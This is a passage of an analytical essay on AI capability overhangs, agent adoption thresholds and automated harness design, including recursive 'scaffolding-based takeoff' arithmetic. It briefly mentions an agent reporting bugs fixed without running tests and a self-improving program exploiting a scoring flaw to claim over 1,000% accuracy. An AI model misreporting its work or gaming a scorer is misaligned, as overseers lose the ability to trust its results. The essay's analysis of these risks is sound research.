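Even so, the arithmetic implies a steep climb rather than an overnight jump. Suppose an agent that can't repair its mistakes starts with an error rate of 10% per step, and developers halve that rate every six months. Over a year and a half, its success rate on the 50-step job rises from 0.5% to 8%, then 28%, then 53%. Jobs of different lengths also become feasible at different times. At 97% reliability per step, an agent completes 74% of 10-step jobs, 22% of 50-step jobs and 0.2% of 200-step jobs. Scores on a benchmark that mixes many lengths will therefore tend to rise smoothly.

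Use of an AI agent can change much faster than its success rate because people either hand over a job or don't. Suppose a repair takes a programmer an hour by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and if it fails, the programmer still has to spend the full hour. The expected time with the agent is 30 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes, where p is its success rate. At 45% the agent adds three minutes per repair, and at 55% it saves three. A programmer who picks the faster method would switch from using the agent for none of these jobs to using it for all of them. If many programmers have similar jobs, they will switch at about the same time.

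### AutoGPT and ChatGPT

These two mechanisms can explain several sudden changes since 2022, but only some of those changes were in capability.

| Case | What was missing before | Capability | Use and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | A simple interface | Changed little | Use jumped |
| AutoGPT, 2023 | A reliable model | No jump from the scaffold | Attention jumped |
| Coding agents, from late 2025 | Reliability on everyday jobs | Rose steadily on most tests | Use jumped among programmers |
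| OpenClaw, 2026 | Easy access to a user's own apps | No measured jump | Attention jumped |

ChatGPT is the clearest example of a stored-up gain. It came out ten months after InstructGPT, and Cotra attributes its much wider use to its interface and marketing. Situational Awareness instead credits training on human feedback, which in OpenAI's tests made people like a small model's answers as much as those of a model more than 100 times larger. But InstructGPT already had that training, so while the training can explain why people found ChatGPT useful, it can't explain why so few had used InstructGPT. OpenAI also improved the underlying model during 2022, so capability rose a little, though far less than use.

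AutoGPT came out before any model was good enough for it. Many people tried it in spring 2023, but Christiano noted that it became popular before it worked in practice. Its design was partly at fault, since METR's simpler loop did better with the same model. But if GPT-4 got 95% of steps right, even a well-designed loop would have failed on 92% of 50-step jobs if it couldn't recover from errors. Scaffolds could still help on some tasks then. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code, did much better than AutoGPT, and tests showed that its separate components mattered.

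AutoGPT's failure is also a reason to doubt that a capability overhang always builds up while people wait for tools. When the tools already exist, gains can't build up for lack of them, but a better model can make the tools useful as soon as it comes out.

### Coding agents since late 2025

That seems to have happened with coding agents. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025 and released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that he didn't use Claude Code every day before Opus 4.5 because he had to correct it too often for it to clearly save time. With the new model, it got most of his everyday problems right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on Codex the same month. Willison's earlier talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes the new models as incremental improvements that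 crossed an "invisible line".

Other programmers noticed the same change. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison quotes, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an essay from Second Thoughts, describes the difference as being able to get useful software from Claude Code without looking at the code. It gives such thresholds as a major reason why AI's effects are hard to predict.

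Most test scores changed much less. Days before Opus 4.5 came out, Willison noted that the best model on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had scored 77.9%, only 0.7 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 raised the record to about 81%. Faulty tasks limited how high any model could score on this benchmark, so it could have hidden a larger improvement. Codex-Max led Sonnet 4.5 by more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 58.1% to 42.8%. But between February and November 2025, METR's time horizons grew no faster than they had since 2024. These measurements suggest that capability kept rising quickly and that most of the apparent jump came from crossing a threshold in usefulness.

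It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from scaffolds. In *AI tribalism*, Lawson (2026) describes going from considering language models unsuitable for real software to having Claude Code write about 90% of his code. He couldn't tell whether the new model, reinforcement learning or the design of Claude Code was responsible. Model and scaffold were also changing together. For example, OpenAI trained Codex-Max to keep working after compaction, which is part of its scaffold.

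The holidays may have made the change look more sudden. According to Willison, many developers spent December experimenting with the new agents and started using them for work in January. The date of the shift is also uncertain, since Willison first linked it to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December, and later to GPT-5.1.

His next inflection point came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which could solve many problems through persistence if he gave it a goal and the right tools. In one later test, Claude models used five microphones to find the source of a beep to within about 40 centimetres. Part of this jump came from release delays unrelated to tooling. Anthropic had announced the related Claude Mythos in April but withheld it because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5, which blocks security work, came out in June, but US export controls made it unavailable after three days,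 and it returned on 1 July.

Willison dates the third to September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and making games. In August, Fable 5 built him a game that looked right but played badly, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a better one that was still dull after 90 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing another of his games and made it fun. The ability improved over several models, but he wanted to keep playing only after the last improvement.

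Three inflection points in twelve months is one every four months, about as often as time horizons have been doubling. A steady trend could produce this experience if each doubling brings another kind of work past its threshold. Willison is one expert user describing his own projects, and he chose the turning points in hindsight, so his account can't show that the underlying models jumped. He was also unsure whether Fable 5.2, the newest model he was using in November 2026, marked a fourth inflection point.

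The economic effect was much less sudden. Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* describes a month in which its writer automated his invoices, built dozens of simulations and replicated three research papers, mainly with Opus 4.5. He thought coding agents already met some definitions of artificial general intelligence, but he found the world "mostly unchanged". Later in 2026, *Joy & Curiosity #105* described developers who could do two weeks' work in a day but then had to wait for a manager to decide what came next. At Amp, the company of its writer, Ball, agents release software and monitor it themselves. Ball has an interest in this view because Amp makes a coding agent, but we would expect such differences between users of similar models if much of the gain won't come until companies change.

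### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through ordinary messaging apps. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, first called it Warelay. Willison dates its first commit, or saved change, to 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5. It became widely known early in 2026, which Second Thoughts attributes to its ability to act autonomously.

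AutoGPT had attracted attention for the same reason, but OpenClaw could use much better models. OpenClaw probably made those models more useful to people who wanted help with messages and errands, because it gave the models access to the user's apps and files. There is no sign that it made the models better at work that other agents could already do. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 repaired almost as many software bugs in OpenClaw as in the best harness. But most people don't use OpenClaw to repair bugs, so a fair test would compare how many everyday tasks people complete with and without it.

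Agents affected share prices more abruptly than they affected the economy. Second Thoughts reports that software companies lost over a trillion dollars in market value in early 2026 because investors feared that coding agents would make mass-market software obsolete. Share prices can fall within days when expectations change, even if customers take years to replace the software.

Second Thoughts also points out that engineers can update agents much more often than models. This should help people use up an overhang in small steps, but it lets a new agent spread widely between model releases, when evaluators who test only new models aren't looking for a change.

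## What happens when AI systems build their own tooling

Most arguments that tooling slows progress assume that people do the tooling work. Engineers read the records of an agent's failed runs, work out what went wrong and edit the harness, then repeat much of this for each new model. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) argues that models now improve too quickly for this manual work to keep up, so the gap between what a model can do and what it achieves in its harness is growing. If agents could do the work themselves, they might close that gap within days of a release, and less overhang would build up. A better harness might also help an agent design the next one.

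### How the loop works

Suppose the login agent keeps reporting bugs as fixed without running the tests. An engineer would notice this in its records and add a check. Automated scaffold design gives the engineer's job to a second agent, the builder, which works in a loop:

1. Run the current harness on a set of tasks that software can score.
2. Save the scores and the traces, which are full records of what the agent read, ran and wrote.
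3. Have the builder read the traces, diagnose the failures and edit the harness.
4. Run the edited harness on the tasks.
5. Keep the edit if the score rises, undo it if the score falls, and start again.

The builder keeps the weights of the model M fixed and looks for the harness H with the highest average score r(M, H, x) over the tasks x. No formula predicts the score from the harness's code, so the builder has to test each idea.

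### Self-improving code from 2023 to 2025

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program, the improver, that prompted a model for better versions of a piece of code and returned the highest-scoring one. The improver is also code, so they ran it on itself. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem, which was to find a hidden rule in noisy data.

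With GPT-4, the average result rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 reinvented several search methods, including one that resembles a technique researchers published after its training data ended. An improver evolved on the test problem also beat the original on five new problems, though the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

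The average result got worse with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, a smaller open model. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by 3% or more. The loop therefore needs a fairly capable model to write the scaffolds. Even with GPT-4, Zelikman and colleagues did not think the scaffolds were better than those written by human experts.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding agent that edits its own code. The first agent had a terminal and a crude file editor. One run took about two weeks and had 80 rounds. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, and that agent read its own test logs, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of itself. The archive also kept mediocre agents, because some of them led to better ones later. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved on a sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The agents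 had added more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and using a model to choose the best.

The final agent also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the final one. But on the public leaderboard, the same model scored 52.8% even with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The comparison is rough because the task samples differ, but it suggests that most of the 40-point gain made up for a poor starting harness.

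*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides which agents to develop based on how productive their descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Faster searches in 2026

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave its builder much more information. The builder, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, could search the code, scores and traces of every earlier harness. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses and took a few hours.

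The builder needed the traces to build good harnesses. In a text-classification experiment, the median harness scored 50.0% when the builder could read them, 34.9% when it got summaries instead, and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had become good enough to do the diagnosis.

On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, the search started from strong hand-built harnesses and raised Opus 4.6's score from 74.7% to 76.4%, a difference of one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, so some of that gain may not carry over to others, although they checked the code for tricks specific to the benchmark. They tested transfer in mathematics, where a harness that looks up similar solved problems raised accuracy on 200 new olympiad-level problems by an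 average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had never used. Ordinary keyword search accounted for 3.4 of those points.

Lin and colleagues started from a harness with only a terminal and used GPT-5.4 both as the agent and as the builder that edited the harness. The builder had to predict which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break, and the system undid edits that failed the next round of tests. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score on Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with the 71.9% that Lin and colleagues report for OpenAI's Codex. (Barbaste and colleagues instead give 71.9% as this system's own score on SWE-bench Verified.) Codex still scored higher on the 30 hardest tasks, 56.7% to 53.3%.

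The evolved harness also raised the Terminal-Bench 2 scores of three models from other developers by 5 to 10 points. It made little difference to the score on a benchmark with different tasks, SWE-bench Verified, which rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more bugs fixed out of 500. The agent did use 12% fewer tokens on that benchmark.

Gains run out partly because the improvements overlap. When Lin and colleagues added parts of the evolved harness to the original one at a time, the memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that runs between the agent's actions) by 2.2. These add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Several of its parts made the agent re-check its work, and on long tasks the repeated checks used up the agent's limited number of turns.

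### Strong models building for weak ones

One model can build the tooling that another model uses. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks test theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone in a story believes or wants. Each builder saw 195 examples, and Qian and colleagues then tested the finished harness on 3,900 questions.

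Averaged over four test sets, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a harness and 76.3% across 57 harnesses. With the best of these, written by GPT-5.5, it scored 91.2%. That is far above the 61.9% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a harness, and just below the 93.9% that GPT-5.4-mini scored with a harness designed by people.

Much of the gain came from giving the model less to do. In the BigToM test set, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change. Builders spotted this pattern, and the best harnesses used fixed rules to help answer every question correctly. Such a score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. On the three other test sets, where the reasoning was harder to turn into rules, the human-designed harness stayed ahead.

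The stronger model gained less from the harnesses, consistent with the plateau in other harness comparisons. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.1% unaided, and harnesses from five builders raised its score by 2 to 16 points. Harnesses from the same builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 8 to 37 points. On a test set where Gemini already scored 98%, the harnesses lowered its average to 96%.

| Source | Model and test | Starting harness | Best automated harness | Best human-designed harness |
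|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% | 71.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2 | 33.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, theory of mind | 48.8% (none) | 91.2% | 93.9% |

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% from that harness's published code, so the true gap may be smaller. Automated design now seems about as good as skilled human work on tasks that software can score, and it is faster. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds in less than a day and a half, whereas METR's manual tuning for two models took weeks of engineers' time. For such tasks, the wait between a new model and a suitable harness could become very short.

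### Whether better scaffolds can design better ones

In 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches AI strategy, considered whether this process could become self-reinforcing, a scenario he called a scaffolding-based takeoff. Scaffolds consist of text and code, and language models can write both. If each generation of scaffolds is better than the last at designing scaffolds, improvement could keep accelerating without any change to the model. Like Christiano, he thought many easy gains might remain because scaffolding had been neglected.

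Cotton-Barratt also considered whether a model limits what even an ideal scaffold can achieve with it. In principle it doesn't, because a scaffold can contain any program, including a complete hand-coded AI that hardly uses the model. Cotton-Barratt called such a scaffold wildly impractical, though the rules that builders wrote for BigToM are a small example of the same approach.

Whether improvement runs away depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. He guessed that the returns would fall slightly short of what that would require, but he had no measurements and stressed his uncertainty about such an important number.

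Suppose the first automated redesign adds 20 points to a capability index with no upper limit, and each later redesign adds 0.6 times as much as the one before. The gains are 20, 12, 7.2, 4.3 and so on. If the first gain is g and the ratio r is below 1, the total gain approaches g/(1 − r), here 20/0.4 = 50 points. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| Ratio of each gain to the last | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
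|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 0.6 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 81.9 | 130.3 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 122.1 | 318.7 | none |

If rounds take equally long, progress is steady when the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's is exactly 1, and it accelerates only when the ratio is higher. A ratio below 1 can still produce a jump if rounds are short. At a ratio of 0.6, a loop that eventually gains 50 points gains 46 of them in its first five rounds. If a round takes three hours, those points arrive within a day. Engineers who needed two months per round would take ten months to gain them.

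### What sets the ratio

The loop can sustain itself only if better harnesses make the builder better at designing harnesses, and better builders produce larger gains. There is good evidence that the builder matters. When Claude Opus 4.7 built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning effort, the average score was 71.1%, and at its highest it was 85.6%. The number of revision rounds correlated only weakly with the final score (0.17), so a good diagnosis seems to matter more than repeated trials.

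Evidence is mixed on whether a better harness makes a better builder. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the agents that did the editing also improved. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the editing instead, gains soon tapered off. But Qian and colleagues compared builders in Cursor, a general coding product, with the same builders in their developers' own harnesses, and the results differed by only 1.3 points on average, which could be chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a crude harness, while all the products in the later comparison were mature. The ratio may therefore start high and fall as the harness improves, in which case assuming a fixed ratio would overstate the eventual total.

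Task feedback also limits the ratio. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third of the tasks that the builder predicted it would fix improved in the next round, five times the rate for random guesses. But it predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke. As a harness improves, there is more to break, so these missed predictions do more harm. A builder can also find a flaw in the scoring. In Zelikman and colleagues' study, one program returned its answers in an unexpected format and received an accuracy of over 1,000%. The loop gets much less feedback on work that software can't score, such as advising a client.

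Testing also takes computing power, and smaller gains take more to confirm. If a harness succeeds on about 75% of attempts, the difference between two harnesses tested on n independent attempts each has a standard error of √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/n). For a gain to be two standard errors above zero, each harness needs 150 attempts if the gain is 10 percentage points and 3,750 if it is 2 points. Testing both harnesses on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but they still rise with the inverse square of the gain. If each round's gain is 0.6 times the last, confirming it would take about 2.8 times as many attempts.

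The firmest limit on what AI systems can gain by building their own tooling is probably that the underlying model stays fixed. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Elicitation or Expansion?* whether automated design lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes. They ran each task up to 128 times and counted how many tasks the model solved at least once.

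On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from a description of a case, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised harness scored 16 points higher than a 120-billion-parameter model on single attempts. With 64 attempts per task, the larger model solved 60% of tasks and the smaller one 56%. In its original harness, the smaller model had solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once. In the optimised harness, it solved 49 of those tasks and 7 others, and most of its single-attempt gain came from the 49 it could already solve.

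Harnesses added more to what the model could do when it could look for information. In a test that requires searching for facts in two steps, the original harness repeated the whole question as its second search and missed one of the pages it needed in all 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just worked out and found that page 125 times. Even so, on the hardest questions, none of the 40 harnesses from one optimisation run made the small model as good as a larger one in the original harness. On hard tasks in simulated phone apps, a better harness helped at most as much as letting the same model reason for longer.

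### When the loop includes training

A builder that can also change the model does not have that limit. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness in a single course of training. On text classification, it did about as well as Lee and colleagues' system, which relies on a much stronger outside builder. This result covers only one small task, but AI developers already train new models on the successful runs of scaffolded agents, so the next model can absorb gains from better harness design.

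Cotton-Barratt thought a mixed takeoff of this kind was the most likely, in which better scaffolds, longer reasoning, further training and faster chip development all reinforce one another. In that case, a ratio of 0.6 for scaffolds alone would be only part of the total.

The most direct evidence on this wider loop is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold, mostly because of AI use in research. Anthropic itself has reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with METR's estimate given its wide error margin. A single estimate of speed can't give the ratio. If AI doubles the pace of research once and the pace then holds, progress is faster but steady. In a runaway loop, the pace would keep rising, for example from 2 times the old rate to 3 and then 4.5, so detecting one would take several such estimates in a row.

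### Migration in days

Agents that write software could also speed up adoption inside companies, which is slow partly because old systems have to be converted. Jarred Sumner's AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. A programmer who converted 500 lines every working day would need more than four years. The cost of conversion kept some companies on mainframes well into the 1990s, and the Bun port suggests that this cost can fall greatly.

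Porting a program is an unusually good task for an agent because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Software can run both on the same input and compare the results. Few people have to agree to the change, and users can carry on as before. A hospital that wants to reorganise its work around AI has no old version to compare with, needs many people's agreement and gets feedback slowly. If managers can judge a new way of working only once a quarter, ten rounds of improvement take two and a half years, however quickly an agent writes the software.
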